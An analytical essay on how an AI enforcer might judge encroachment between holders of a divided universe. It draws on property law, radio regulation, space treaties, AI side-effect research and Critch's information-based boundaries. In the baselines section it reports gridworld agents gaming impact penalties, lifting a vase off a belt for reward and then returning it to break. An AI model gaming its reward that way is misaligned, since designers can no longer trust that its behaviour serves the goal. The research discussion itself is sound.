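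The economist Gene Callahan raised a more serious objection, which Murphy quotes and answers in *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard's Critics Actually Read* (2015). Callahan argues that enjoyment is subjective, so if I say that I can't enjoy my property while it is full of radio waves, Rothbard can't show that I'm wrong. Murphy replies that this proves too much. A driver whose bumper you tap at a red light can claim a billion dollars in psychic damage, but nobody concludes that we must either pay such claims or ban cars.

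Murphy is right that claiming harm doesn't settle the matter, so someone has to decide which complaints to believe. Human courts do this by asking what would bother an ordinary person, but there is no ordinary holder of a galaxy. A holder who wants Andromeda dark and empty might sincerely believe that the glow of the Milky Way ruins everything it bargained for, while one who wants to fill Andromeda with computers wouldn't care. If the enforcer accepts the first holder's complaint, it gives that holder a veto over industry in every galaxy within sight. If it dismisses the complaint as eccentric, it is judging what a galaxy should be used for.

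The Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* describes a hypothetical person who dreads other people's photons and refuses any compensation. It then discusses an answer from the political philosopher Nicola Mulkeen, who argues that people aren't responsible for crossings they have no reasonable way to avoid. Nobody can survive without breathing or live normally without moving about, so others can't forbid these things. This would protect some waste heat, but as the column notes, much then depends on which activities count as normal, which seems to be a matter of social convention. Running one computer may be normal, but it is hard to say whether surrounding a hundred billion stars with computers is.

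The column also discusses a proposal by the philosopher David Sobel to allow infringements that produce enough social gain. An act causing an amount *N* of harm, for example, might be permissible if it produced at least 20*N* of gain. Mulkeen objects that this would permit severe harm to a few people if the total gain were large enough, and the column's reply is that the rule could be limited to trivial crossings. Neither version would help an enforcer much, since the holders have no common scale for weighing one holder's harm against another's gain.

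Causation is also hard to prove. According to a 2009 Econlib post, the requirements Rothbard sets for victims of pollution would let a million people pollute freely if they all did it at once, because nobody could prove that any one of them caused a given injury. The same problem would arise with an infrared glow from billions of stars that belonged to many holders.

### Forbid the crossing, or allow it and charge for it

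So far, encroachment has meant something the enforcer stops. The enforcer could instead allow the act and make the responsible party compensate anyone it harms. In *Response to Bork and Landsburg* (2013), Friedman explains the difference with cars. I need your consent to drive your car, but not to drive mine near it, even though I might dent yours. If I do dent it and it's my fault, I owe you the repairs. Lawyers call the first kind of protection a *property rule* and the second a *liability rule*.

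In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives two main objections to permitting every crossing as long as the victim is fully compensated. The first is that the person who crosses keeps all the gains. Suppose a star is worth 10 units to you and 100 to me. If I may take it and compensate you, I pay 10 and keep the other 90. If I have to ask first, you can hold out for a good part of the 90. The second is that people dread some acts even when they know they will be compensated, so a general permission would leave everyone afraid that these acts will happen to them.

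Nozick allows exceptions where finding the owner and asking first would cost too much and the act isn't one that people fear. Friedman's example is a lost and starving hunter who breaks into a locked cabin to telephone for help and leaves money for the damage. Friedman adds that the payment has to rise if some offenders escape. If only one in ten is caught, each offender caught should pay ten times the damage.

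Between galaxies, the exception for crossings where asking first is impractical would cover nearly every crossing, because five million years pass between a question and its answer. A holder would end up with little more than a right to compensation for whatever its neighbours chose to take. Collecting it is difficult as well, because the debtor's wealth is in another galaxy. The drafters could have each holder set aside a reserve of matter inside its neighbour's share, which the enforcer would use to settle claims by mass. That seems fine for a mined asteroid, but no amount of matter would compensate a holder who wanted darkness for light entering its share.

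In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase questioned whether the victim is always easy to identify, arguing that harm of this sort is reciprocal. A railway's smoke damages a farmer's orchard, but an order to stop the smoke harms the railway, so the choice is which harm to avoid. Rothbard, who disliked the argument, illustrates it with smoke that does $100,000 of damage and a device that stops it for $80,000. If the farmer has the right to clean air, the railway installs the device because that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the railway has the right to emit smoke, the farmer pays the railway to install it. If the device cost $120,000, nobody would install it under either rule. So if bargaining costs nothing, the law determines who pays but not whether the device is installed.

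Rothbard objects that who pays matters a great deal to the people paying. The farmer may also love the orchard and value it at $1 million. The law then does change what happens, because a farmer with a right to clean air would refuse any offer the railway could afford, while one without it could never raise the money to stop the smoke. His objection seems correct, but the subjectivity he uses against Coase also undermines his own test, which needs a court to find that radio waves don't interfere with anybody's enjoyment.

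After a cosmic division, bargaining is about as hard as it could be, so holders are likely to be stuck with whatever the original rule gave them. Coase's point that harm is reciprocal still applies. A ban on waste heat takes something from a holder who wants to run machines, and permission takes something from one who wants darkness, so neither rule is a neutral starting point.

### Where courts drew the line

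The common law has long used both a crossing test and a harm test. *Trespass* protects an owner's exclusive possession, and the owner can sue without showing any damage. To sue for *nuisance*, which protects the use and enjoyment of land, the owner has to show a substantial interference. This arrangement worked tolerably well while the things crossing boundaries were people, cattle and fallen trees.

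In *Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co* (1959), the Supreme Court of Oregon considered whether airborne pollution was a trespass or only a nuisance. An aluminium plant near Troutdale released about 800 pounds of fluorides a day between 1951 and 1956, and some of it settled on a neighbouring ranch, where cattle ate it with the grass and were poisoned. The trial court awarded the ranchers $91,500. The company argued that invisible gas and dust could at most be a nuisance, which mattered because nuisance claims went back only two years and trespass claims six.

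The court held that it was trespass. Earlier judges had found trespass in shotgun pellets, soot and spray from a cooling tower, and the court saw no reason to treat smaller particles differently. It cited *E* = *mc*² as a reason not to think of trespass in terms of visible things, and extended the definition to energy that only a physicist could measure.

Taken literally, that definition would have made any lamplight reaching a neighbour's land a trespass, but the Supreme Court of Oregon limited it later in the same opinion. It said that a candle beam on a drive-in cinema's screen would be too trivial to count, as a grain of sand ordinarily would be. Floodlights on the screen were a harder case, because the court had rejected a drive-in cinema's complaint about them in 1948. The court explained that the light in that case had intruded, but that the law did not protect so delicate a use of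 land. It added that the cinema might have won if the neighbour had aimed the lights at the screen on purpose. The chief justice agreed that the ranchers should win but rejected this way of reconciling the two cases. The crossing test now also depended on the size of the intrusion, whether the use of the land deserved protection and, potentially, the intruder's motive.

The Colorado Supreme Court was more cautious in *Public Service Company of Colorado v. Van Wyk* (2001). A utility had doubled the voltage on a power line to 230,000 volts, and homeowners next to it complained of noise, electromagnetic fields and radiation. The court decided that something intangible could be a trespass only if it physically damaged the property, which the homeowners had not alleged. It feared that a looser rule would bring a flood of suits from "pestered property owners".

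The Colorado Supreme Court let the nuisance claim go ahead. To win, the homeowners would have to show an interference that a normal person in the community would find offensive, annoying or inconvenient, and a judge or jury would weigh the harm against the usefulness of the power line. The state's utilities commission had approved the upgrade and called the expected noise reasonable, without setting a limit in decibels. The court said that if the commission had set one, it would have become the standard, and noise within it would not have counted as an interference. Without one, the company had to go back and argue about what was reasonable.

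Aircraft caused the best-known problem for the crossing test. Under an old maxim, landowners owned everything above their land up to the heavens. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), military planes had been passing 83 feet above a North Carolina chicken farm, and about 150 frightened birds had died flying into walls. The US Supreme Court ruled that the farmers were owed compensation for flights so low and frequent. But it rejected the idea that they owned all the air above their land, because every flight across the country would then expose the airline to countless suits. Other courts drew the line at the height an owner actually used. One found a trespass at 100 feet because the trees on the land grew that tall.

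Claeys, in *On the Use and Abuse of Overflight Column Doctrine* (2013), doubts that the rule was ever as rigid as in the usual story, where new technology made it absurd. In 1867, for example, a Pennsylvania judge hearing a complaint about a coal-burning flour mill quoted the maxim but held that, in practice, a man could insist on only as much air as his health, comfort and property required. On Claeys's account, judges knew that the maxim was there to protect the useful enjoyment of land, and they adjusted it for aircraft accordingly. A machine enforcer could do the same only if the drafters wrote down the rule's purpose, and holders would probably disagree about what that was.

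### The neighbour who arrives later

A harm test must also specify whether it matters who was there first. In the English case of *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), a confectioner had pounded ingredients in a large mortar for more than 20 years. The doctor next door had no complaint until he built a consulting room against the shared wall, where the vibration made it hard to work. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Long use can create a right under English law, but only if the neighbour could have objected and didn't, and the doctor had no grounds to object before he built the consulting room.

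Rothbard thinks this was unjust. In his view, an airport that makes a certain level of noise over empty land has earned the right to keep making that much, and people who build houses there later can object only to an increase. He approves of a New York court that in 1932 refused to shut down a coke oven for a woman who had knowingly moved into an industrial district. The Supreme Court of Arizona reached a compromise in 1972, after a developer built a retirement town next to a cattle feedlot. It ordered the feedlot to leave for the residents' sake, but made the developer pay for the move.

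Without a rule of priority, any holder could shut down a neighbor's old activity by building something sensitive to it. For example, it could build a telescope so sensitive that the neighbor's starlight swamps it, then complain of interference. But Rothbard's rule encourages holders to emit early. If early emissions earn a permanent right, a holder that might want Dyson swarms in a million years has a reason to fill its galaxy with heaters it doesn't need now.

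Over long distances, it may be unclear who was first. Suppose someone in the Milky Way lit a lamp two million years ago, and someone in Andromeda built a telescope one million years ago. The lamp is older, but its light won't reach Andromeda for another half a million years, so to an enforcer there the telescope came first. According to special relativity, the order in this case also depends on the observer's motion. A traveller heading from the Milky Way towards Andromeda at more than 40% of the speed of light would calculate that the telescope is older.

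It would be better to drop the question and fix each holder's allowance in the original agreement, whether or not anyone is using it yet. A holder who wants less light than the allowance can build a shield. Rothbard says much the same about noise in cities: "he who wants a soundproof room must pay for its installation."

### Numbers for radio, adjectives for the Moon

International radio rules use both a harm test and fixed limits. The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, define interference as *harmful* if it endangers a safety service such as navigation, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts any other lawful radio service. This test relies on qualitative terms such as "seriously". The regulations also define *permissible* interference, which stays within published numerical limits, and *accepted* interference,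 which exceeds those limits with the agreement of the countries affected.

One ITU rule sets a clever limit for geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator. Every radio receiver has noise of its own, which engineers express as a temperature. A new network has to coordinate with an existing one if it would raise that network's noise temperature by more than 6%. The threshold scales with the noise already present, so nobody has to ask what the signal was carrying or how much it mattered to its owner.

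The ITU also had to deal with many small sources. In 2000 it capped the combined power that constellations in lower orbits may deliver to geostationary receivers, then divided that cap among individual constellations, assuming there would be the equivalent of about three and a half of them. SpaceX, which runs by far the largest constellation, argues that these limits are out of date and needlessly strict. American regulators began a review in 2025, and governments can next change the international limits at a conference in 2027. A division of galaxies would have no such conference, so its drafters would have to guess the number of sources correctly at the start or tie each source's allowance to the number of holders.

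Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires a country to consult others before going ahead with a planned activity if it has reason to believe the activity would cause "potentially harmful interference" with theirs. The treaty neither defines harmful interference nor sets a numerical limit for it, and the duty is only to consult, so a country may still proceed afterwards. The same article forbids harmful contamination, which is the basis for rules about carrying microbes to other planets. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, describes the space treaties as full of undefined terms and contrasts them with the ITU, which has clear rules but a very narrow mandate.

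The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon that the United States launched in 2020, are an attempt to make Article IX more concrete. A country working on the Moon may announce a *safety zone*, an area where its operations, or an accident, could reasonably cause harmful interference. The zone should be reasonable in size, based on accepted science and engineering, and it should change as the work changes and end when the work does. Others are supposed to coordinate before they enter. The Accords had 59 signatories by December 2025, according to Sandler. They still set no maximum width for a zone.

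The test could be a fixed limit, such as a minimum distance. When Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from an old robotic probe in 1969, its exhaust sandblasted the probe with lunar dust. In 2011, NASA recommended that future missions land at least two kilometres from the Apollo sites. That distance may be more than a small lander needs and not enough for a large one, but any pilot can check whether they have kept to it.

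Without a numerical limit, a zone against interference can become a claim to territory. O'Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?* (2021), argues that safety zones already are such claims, since they exclude others and Article II of the treaty bans national appropriation by any means. O'Brien would let others into the zones so long as they work there safely. The United States takes a different view, according to The Space Review's *Space mining*. It holds that a mining company doesn't own the ground under its equipment, but does own the equipment and any rights against interference that come with it. A United Nations working group has discussed space mining law since 2021, and its members still disagree widely. Sandler proposes regular meetings at which the treaty's parties could agree on what its terms mean, because amending it looks politically hopeless. Until they do,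 "harmful interference" in space means whatever the countries concerned can agree on at the time. An AI enforcer in Andromeda couldn't settle the meaning this way because it would have nobody to negotiate with.

### What each test costs the enforcer

The radio rules offer a model for combining the tests. The ITU's engineers worked out what harms a receiver and set numerical limits accordingly, so nobody normally has to prove harm. The founders of a division could do the same while negotiating it, by bargaining over harm and then writing down limits on light, heat and dust. A holder who cares unusually about darkness could give up some stars in exchange for a lower limit. The founders could keep the crossing test for manufactured objects, since no holder needs to send them across.

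This will sometimes give the wrong answer. A faint effect may do serious damage that nobody foresaw, as in Rothbard's example of radio waves that cause cancer, and the enforcer would have to allow it. But a harm test would require the enforcer to judge what each holder's galaxy is for, and the table shows how much that would demand of it.

| Test | Evidence the enforcer needs | Neutrality between values | How holders could game it |
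|---|---|---|---|
| Any crossing | Little: that something entered without consent, and where it came from | Ignores what holders want, but a ban on all light and heat favours those who want to be left alone over those who want to build | Withhold consent to harmless light and demand a price for it; disguise a probe as a natural rock |
| Actual harm | A lot: how the holder uses the share, what would have happened otherwise, and which neighbour caused the loss | Poor, because the enforcer must decide whose complaints are reasonable | Exaggerate the harm; build something fragile near the border; hide among many other sources |
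| Fixed limit | A reliable measurement and a way to divide the total among several sources | Good once the number exists, although the number itself suits some holders better than others | Stay just under the limit; split one large source among partners; use an effect that has no limit |

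## Turning the test into quantities a machine can measure

To enforce a limit on spillover, a machine needs more than the number. If the founders of a division agree on "no more than a thousandth of a watt per square metre", the enforcer still has to know where to put the meter, how long to leave it there, how much of the reading comes from nature, and which neighbour is responsible for the rest.

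Gas is a simpler example than light. Suppose a stream of gas drifts out of holder A's share and into holder B's, where B burns it in fusion plants. When the two sign the division, B receives 100 units a year. The agreement lets A take up to 15 units a year from the stream before it crosses the border.

### A clause with six parts

To test whether A has taken too much, the enforcer first needs a *measured quantity*, such as the units of gas that reach B each year. It also needs a *baseline*, because 50 units is neither a lot nor a little until you know how much should have arrived. No stream is perfectly steady, so the clause needs a *tolerance*, which is the departure from the baseline that B must accept, and a *time window* over which to average. The gas may have run short for reasons that have nothing to do with A, so there must be a *causal link* to A. And if B sold A the gas, nobody has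 encroached, so the last part is the *absence of B's consent*. Put together, A encroaches on B if

*k* × *s* × (*Q* − *Q*₀) > *ε*  and  *c* = 0

where

- *Q* is the measured quantity in B's share, averaged over a window of length *T*;
- *Q*₀ is the baseline for the same window;
- *s* is the direction that the clause forbids, −1 for a shortfall (missing gas) and +1 for an excess (unwanted heat);
- *k* is the fraction of the departure that A caused, from 0 to 1;
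- *ε* is the tolerance, in the same units as *Q*;
- *c* is 1 if B consented to the effect and 0 if not.

Suppose the stream shrinks naturally to 60 units and A takes 10, so B gets 50. If the baseline is the 100 units at signing, the shortfall is 50 and A caused a fifth of it, so the left-hand side is 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the tolerance is 15, A has not encroached.

A similar exception appears in AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems, treats an AI's side effects as a stand-in for harm to other people, and notes that the AI need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

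The measured quantity has to grow with the damage. If the clause only tested whether B's gas supply was intact, A would have no reason to stop after the first unit. It also has to be the right quantity. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses points for every kilogram of waste. It may pick a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a lot of oxygen. A drafter who limits dust by mass makes the same mistake if some dust is corrosive, and the remedy is a separate clause for each kind. Finally, the enforcer must be able to measure the quantity. Forethought points out that computers running one person's idea of bliss and computers running copies of another person would plausibly look much the same from space. A clause about what a neighbour's machines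 are computing would therefore be much harder to check than one about how much heat they give off.

The window and the tolerance depend on each other. If the stream varies at random by about 10 units from year to year, its average over a century varies by only about 1, so a longer window allows a tighter tolerance. But a long window is easy to exploit. A could take nothing for eight years and then the entire 60 units for two, leaving none for B's plants in those two years, and still average 12 units a year over the decade, which is within the allowance. Writing the clause twice, with a loose tolerance over a short window and a tight one over a long window, fixes this. American air-quality standards do the same for nitrogen dioxide, with limits of 100 parts per billion over an hour and 53 over a year.

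### What B should have received

The baseline is the hardest part of the clause to choose. The table gives B's shortfall, in units per year, against four possible baselines. It leaves out the correction for cause, so *k* = 1 throughout.

| Baseline | Stream has dwindled to 60, and A's new scoop takes 10 | Stream has swelled to 200, and A's new scoop takes 100 | Stream is at 60, and A stops a gift of 20 that it had long added | Stream is at 60, and A has widened its scoop by 1 a year for 30 years |
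|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state at signing | 50 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| A had done nothing since signing | 10 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| A had done nothing new this year | 10 | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| A had acted as agreed | None | 85 | None | 15 |

The state at signing is an easy baseline to record, but it gives absurd results. A is held responsible when the stream shrinks by itself, and can take 100 units when the stream swells. The causal factor *k* corrects the first error but not the second, because B's supply hasn't changed and there is no shortfall to attribute. B could also cheat by pumping some of its own gas into the stream just before the signing.

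If the baseline is a world in which A has done nothing since signing, natural changes don't count against A. But A can then undo its own good deeds, however destructively, without violating the clause. Suppose A deflects a comet that would have shattered one of B's planets, then shatters that planet a thousand years later. B is no worse off than if A had never acted, so the clause doesn't count this as encroachment.

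Measuring only the effect of A's latest act would detect the destruction of the planet, but it works poorly for the last column. There, A widens its scoop slightly each year, and every earlier theft becomes part of the baseline. After 60 years the whole stream is gone, yet no single year shows a shortfall of more than one unit.

The agreed conduct seems the best baseline, though it also fails if the drafters are careless. If the stream shrinks to 15 units, an allowance of 15 units lets A take everything, so it would be better to allow A 15% of whatever flows. An agreement that only forbids encroachment provides no baseline, because the enforcer must still define encroachment. The drafters should also avoid counting the allowance twice, since a baseline that already subtracts 15 units, combined with a tolerance of another 15, lets A take 30.

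### What AI researchers learned about baselines

Researchers who wanted AI systems to avoid side effects had already tried the first three of these baselines. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that earns a reward for its task minus a penalty proportional to the distance between the world's current state and a baseline state. The experiments took place in *gridworlds*, simple simulated rooms in which the agent moves one square at a time.

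One room was a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with two of the three penalties tested went out of their way to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. An enforcer told to keep every share as it was at signing would have the same reason to stop B from burning its own gas.

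In another room, a vase was about to fall off the belt, and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. The rescue counted as a deviation from a world in which the agent had done nothing. With several versions of the penalty, the agent therefore lifted the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The *stepwise* baseline removed this incentive by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action.

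The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase lands, it would have broken whatever the agent did in the last second, so the baseline doesn't attribute the breakage to the agent. The usual fix is to compare a forecast of what happens if the agent lets go of the vase with a forecast of what happens if it doesn't. That catches the drop but not every delayed effect. An agent that has to open the front door to go shopping gets its penalty when it opens the door, and then has no reason to close it.

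"Doing nothing" can also be a dangerous baseline. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that a driving agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. Similarly, if A is steering a star past B's planets, stopping halfway may be the worst thing A can do.

Lindner and colleagues add the problem of chaos. In many systems a tiny disturbance eventually changes every detail, so the worlds with and without the agent's act look completely different even if the act was harmless. An error of 15 metres in Earth's position today makes its place in its orbit unpredictable in 100 million years, and practically anything A does nearby would disturb B's planets by a similar amount. Lindner and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion to compare probabilities instead of single histories. For the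 enforcer, this means *Q*₀ should be an expected value over all the ways nature might have turned out, and should measure totals, such as tonnes of gas, rather than the position of each planet.

Later work has mostly named a safe default instead of deriving one. In Overman and Bayati (2026), *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the designer picks a cautious action, such as deferring to a human, and several weaker AI systems score how far each proposed action departs from it. The method then adjusts its tolerance, becoming stricter after each bad outcome and looser after each good one. That could suit minor spillovers, but it tightens only after a failure, so it's no use against a harm that can happen only once. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related baseline by Vanessa Kosoy, which is an agent's expected performance if it handed every decision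 to a human. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have studied unrequested changes by language-model agents mostly when testing a model, for instance by having it use simulated tools.

The older penalties also allow a large enough reward to outweigh any fixed penalty. That was deliberate, since some useful tasks can't be done without side effects, but A shouldn't be able to justify taking B's gas by placing a high value on it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks the agent's objectives, so that the agent pursues its task only after satisfying the safety terms, one of which penalises large changes in what the agent expects to remain achievable. The clause for A and B likewise leaves A's gain out of the inequality.

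AI researchers had a good reason to avoid the fourth baseline. Vika explains in reply to a commenter that the baseline is supposed to describe what happens by default, because saying what *should* happen usually takes human input for each new environment. The holders of a division can supply that input more easily, since they are writing a document about what each of them should do.

### A boundary made of information

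The clause works only for quantities that somebody thought of in advance. The AI researcher Andrew Critch attempted something more general in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), a definition of boundary crossing that mentions no physical quantity at all. Critch had living things in mind, from single cells to humanity as a whole, and divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- the *interior* (*V*, for "viscera"), such as a person's organs and thoughts, or a holder's citizens and computers;
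- the *active boundary* (*O*, for output; Critch writes *A*), which the interior mostly controls, such as hands or transmitters;
- the *passive boundary* (*P*), which the outside mostly controls, such as eyes or antennas;
- the *environment* (*E*), which is everything else.

If the boundary is intact, the environment affects the interior only through the boundary. For example, light from a lamp affects your brain through your eyes. Once you know the state of your eyes and brain, knowing about the lamp doesn't help you predict what your brain does next. Statisticians call a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest in this way a *Markov blanket*.

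Critch measures how far a real boundary falls short of this ideal with *mutual information*, the number of bits that learning one thing tells you about another. The *infiltration* at a given moment is

*I*( (*V*′, *O*′) ; *E* | *V*, *O*, *P* )

where the primes mark the next moment and the bar means "given". In words, it is how much the present environment tells you about the next interior and the next actions, if you already know the present interior and boundary. Critch then combines the moments, for example by taking the average or the maximum. A mirror-image quantity, *exfiltration*, measures what leaks out.

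Suppose the interior is a single bit. At each step, it has a 10% chance of copying a bit from the environment, bypassing the boundary. Otherwise it is set at random. The environment's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the interior bit matches it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Knowing the environment's bit therefore reduces the uncertainty about the interior bit from 1 bit to about 0.993 bits, so the infiltration is about 0.007 bits per step. If the interior copied the environment's bit at every step, the infiltration would be 1 bit per step.

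A measure based on information and causation would appeal to an enforcer because it could apply to technology nobody has invented yet. Critch also suspects that very different parties could agree on it more easily than on anything that reflects one party's tastes, because these concepts mean the same to all of them. A division needs that neutrality. Critch labels his suggestion as speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to be found.

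### Where the bits mislead

Infiltration is measured in bits, which are a poor guide to damage. A stray particle that gets past B's shielding and flips the one bit that opens a reactor valve adds at most one bit of infiltration. A stream of particles that scrambles a store of random numbers could add billions of bits without harming anyone.

The measure also gives small influences too little weight. If the outside sets the interior bit 20% of the time instead of 10%, its control doubles but the infiltration roughly quadruples, from 0.007 to 0.029 bits. If ten neighbours each set the bit 1% of the time, each using a separate coin, together they control it as often as one neighbour setting it 10% of the time, but their combined infiltration is only about 0.0007 bits, a tenth as much. Holders could therefore hide an intrusion by splitting it into smaller ones.

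The measure also depends on a probability distribution over histories, which somebody has to choose. Suppose the outside bit is 1 in 99% of cases instead of half. The same mechanism reaches into the interior just as often, but the infiltration drops to about 0.0003 bits. If the outside bit is always 1, the infiltration is zero, because a constant bit carries no information. A neighbour who burns B's computers with a perfectly predictable beam would therefore score zero, even if the beam bypassed the boundary entirely. In a distribution where nothing ever happens to B, almost any line drawn around B looks like an intact boundary.

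Messages are a more serious problem. When B's antenna picks up a hostile program and B's computers run it, the program passes from the environment through the passive boundary to the interior. The formula takes the passive boundary as given, so the environment adds no further information and the infiltration is zero. Critch's fuller definition offers some protection, because it also requires that the same decision rule continue to describe the system. A program that wiped out B would violate this requirement. But the enforcer would detect the violation only after the fact, and it might barely detect a program that left B running smoothly with slightly altered goals.

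The same gap can make the formula miss an invasion fleet. Suppose B's share is a region of space, and the drafters treat an outer shell one light-year thick as the boundary. If the enforcer updates its picture every month, nothing can cross the shell between updates, since even light needs a year. Any fleet becomes part of the boundary before it reaches the interior, and because the formula takes the boundary as given, it detects no infiltration of the interior. It might detect some only in B's own equipment near the outer edge. Critch left the length of the time step for later work and doubted that it was crucial. That may be right for a living cell, but for a region light-years across, the length can determine whether an invasion counts.

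### Following things that move

Another objection is that a Markov blanket cannot follow anything that moves. Suppose a model's variables are the contents of small patches of space and time, and a grasshopper may jump left or right. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so if it covers both possible landing places it includes some empty air, and if it covers neither it leaves out the grasshopper. The alignment researcher who raised this objection later withdrew it, and others never accepted it. One reply is to attach the variables to the grasshopper, so that its position becomes one of its properties.

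*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) instead lets the blanket's membership change over time. Its algorithm labels each part of a system as object, boundary or surroundings, and relabels the parts as the object moves. But finding blankets is NP-hard even when nothing moves, and motion makes it harder. For an NP-hard problem, no known method handles every case without the amount of computation growing explosively with the problem's size.

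The boundaries such an algorithm finds may also depend on the model it uses. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues criticise neuroscientists and philosophers who treat blankets as real edges of minds and organisms. They argue that a blanket is a feature of somebody's model of the world, and that treating it as a feature of the world itself requires extra assumptions. If so, two enforcers with different models could draw different boundaries around the same holder without either making a mathematical error.

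These difficulties matter less for a division than for a theory of living things, because the enforcer doesn't have to discover where B ends. B's share is whatever the agreement lists, and if it lists stars, the share moves with them.

### Asking what A changed

A better repair is to replace correlation with intervention, measuring what happens to the interior bit when you set the outside bit by hand. In the toy case, setting the outside bit to 1 gives the interior bit a 55% chance of being 1, and setting it to 0 gives a 45% chance. The difference is 10 percentage points, however often the outside bit would have been 1 on its own. The measure now counts the predictable beam's full effect, and ten neighbours with an effect of 1% each add up to 10%.

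The enforcer should define *k*, the fraction of the departure that A caused, in the same way. It calculates *Q* with A's actual conduct and again with A's agreed conduct, leaving nature and all the other holders as they were. The difference is A's effect, and dividing it by the whole departure from the baseline gives *k*. If the baseline is the value *Q* would have had if A had acted as agreed, then *k* is 1 and the enforcer doesn't need a separate test of causation.

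The enforcer can't rerun a galaxy, so it needs a model of how gas, light and machines behave. That seems manageable for a stream of gas, but it becomes harder when several causes overlap. Suppose B's plant needs 40 units, the stream carries 60, and A and a third holder, C, each take 25. Either withdrawal alone would have shut the plant. The plant would have closed even if A had taken nothing, and the same is true of C, so if the clause measures closures, neither of them caused this one. If it measures gas, each took 25 units. Drafters should choose quantities that add up across sources wherever they can.

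Where they can't, there is a formula called the *Shapley value*, which adds the parties one at a time in every possible order and averages the difference each makes. A and C would each get half the closure. The formula is reasonable but only a convention, so the holders would have to agree on it beforehand.

Interventions also help detect hostile messages, but they flag welcome ones too. If the enforcer changes the environment and lets B's antenna respond, a hostile program has a large effect on B's interior, but so does every letter, song and scientific paper that B was glad to receive. Critch's example of a harmless crossing is two single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA, each in accordance with its own way of making decisions. Separating harmless crossings from hostile ones this way depends entirely on *c*, and a hostile program may work by getting B to open up.

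### Which parts are ready

A drafter could write almost the whole clause today for a short list of physical quantities. Mass, power per unit area and dust per year all have units and known ways to measure them. The parties can negotiate numbers for the window and tolerance. Consent can be a signed record that names the effect, the amount and the period, which the enforcer can check without knowing why B agreed. The enforcer can also compute the agreed baseline if the agreement states each holder's allowance as a formula and physics already describes well how natural processes affect the quantity.

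No formula settles which quantities belong on the list, and the enforcer allows every effect the list omits. Measuring infiltration would not automatically cover those effects, because it misses predictable attacks and anything that comes in through the senses. It could at most prompt an enforcer to look more closely. Measuring B's lost options would come nearer to what people mean by harm. Krakovna and colleagues do this in their gridworlds by calculating how much harder each possible state of the room has become to reach, then averaging over all the states. They concede that the exact calculation is unworkable in anything larger, and that people care about reaching some states much more than others. Someone would have to weight the states by importance, and the holders would not agree on the weights.

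## Probes and other matter that copies itself

A probe that copies itself does most of its damage long after it arrives. The asteroid that the stray probe is mining in Andromeda is worth almost nothing, so the loss would be trivial under a clause based on the mass taken. By the time the loss is large, the enforcer may face billions of probes. A drafter therefore has to decide how early in the journey encroachment begins, and who is responsible for copies the original builder never saw.

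### From the factory to the first copy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what such a journey might involve, using only technology that seems compatible with known physics. They distinguish the *replicator*, the part that copies itself, from the whole probe, which also carries a rocket for braking. Judging from seeds, acorns and bacteria, they think a replicator could weigh about 30 grams, and they take an upper limit of 500 tonnes from an older design. A fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun, would accelerate the probe, so nearly all of the probe's mass is fuel for stopping.

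| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Launch mass | Probes per target galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 2 |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kg | 40 |

The fastest probes need so many spares because, at 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of an exploding hand grenade. On the longest trips, dust would destroy about 30 of every 31 probes. By the same formula, dust between the galaxies would destroy fewer than one in a thousand on the way to Andromeda.

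An enforcer that treats building a self-replicating probe as encroachment has the most time to act, but it would stop practically everyone. As Armstrong and Sandberg point out, even a spaceship carrying several couples and a factory counts as a self-replicating probe.

*Launch* is more specific, but can be hard to detect. Accelerating a 5-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as the world's power stations generate in two and a half weeks, assuming half the energy is wasted. Nobody could hide that on Earth, but a Dyson swarm collects that much energy in less than a ten-millionth of a second. Slower probes need far less. A 30-gram replicator moving at 1% of the speed of light has about as much energy as three or four American homes use in a year, and it could still cross the Milky Way in 10 million years.

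The direction of a launch doesn't reveal its target either. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 4 billion galaxies reachable at 99% of the speed of light. If they are spread evenly over the sky, roughly 250,000 of them lie behind Andromeda. A sensible holder heading for one of those would steer around Andromeda's dust, but an enforcer could hardly treat every launch in that direction as an attack.

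An enforcer learns almost nothing new about a probe between launch and arrival, because nobody is likely to spot a few kilograms of machinery between galaxies. Arrival is easier to notice because the probe brakes by firing a rocket forwards, towards its destination. Some probes might brake less noticeably, using a magnetic sail that pushes against the galaxy's magnetic field.

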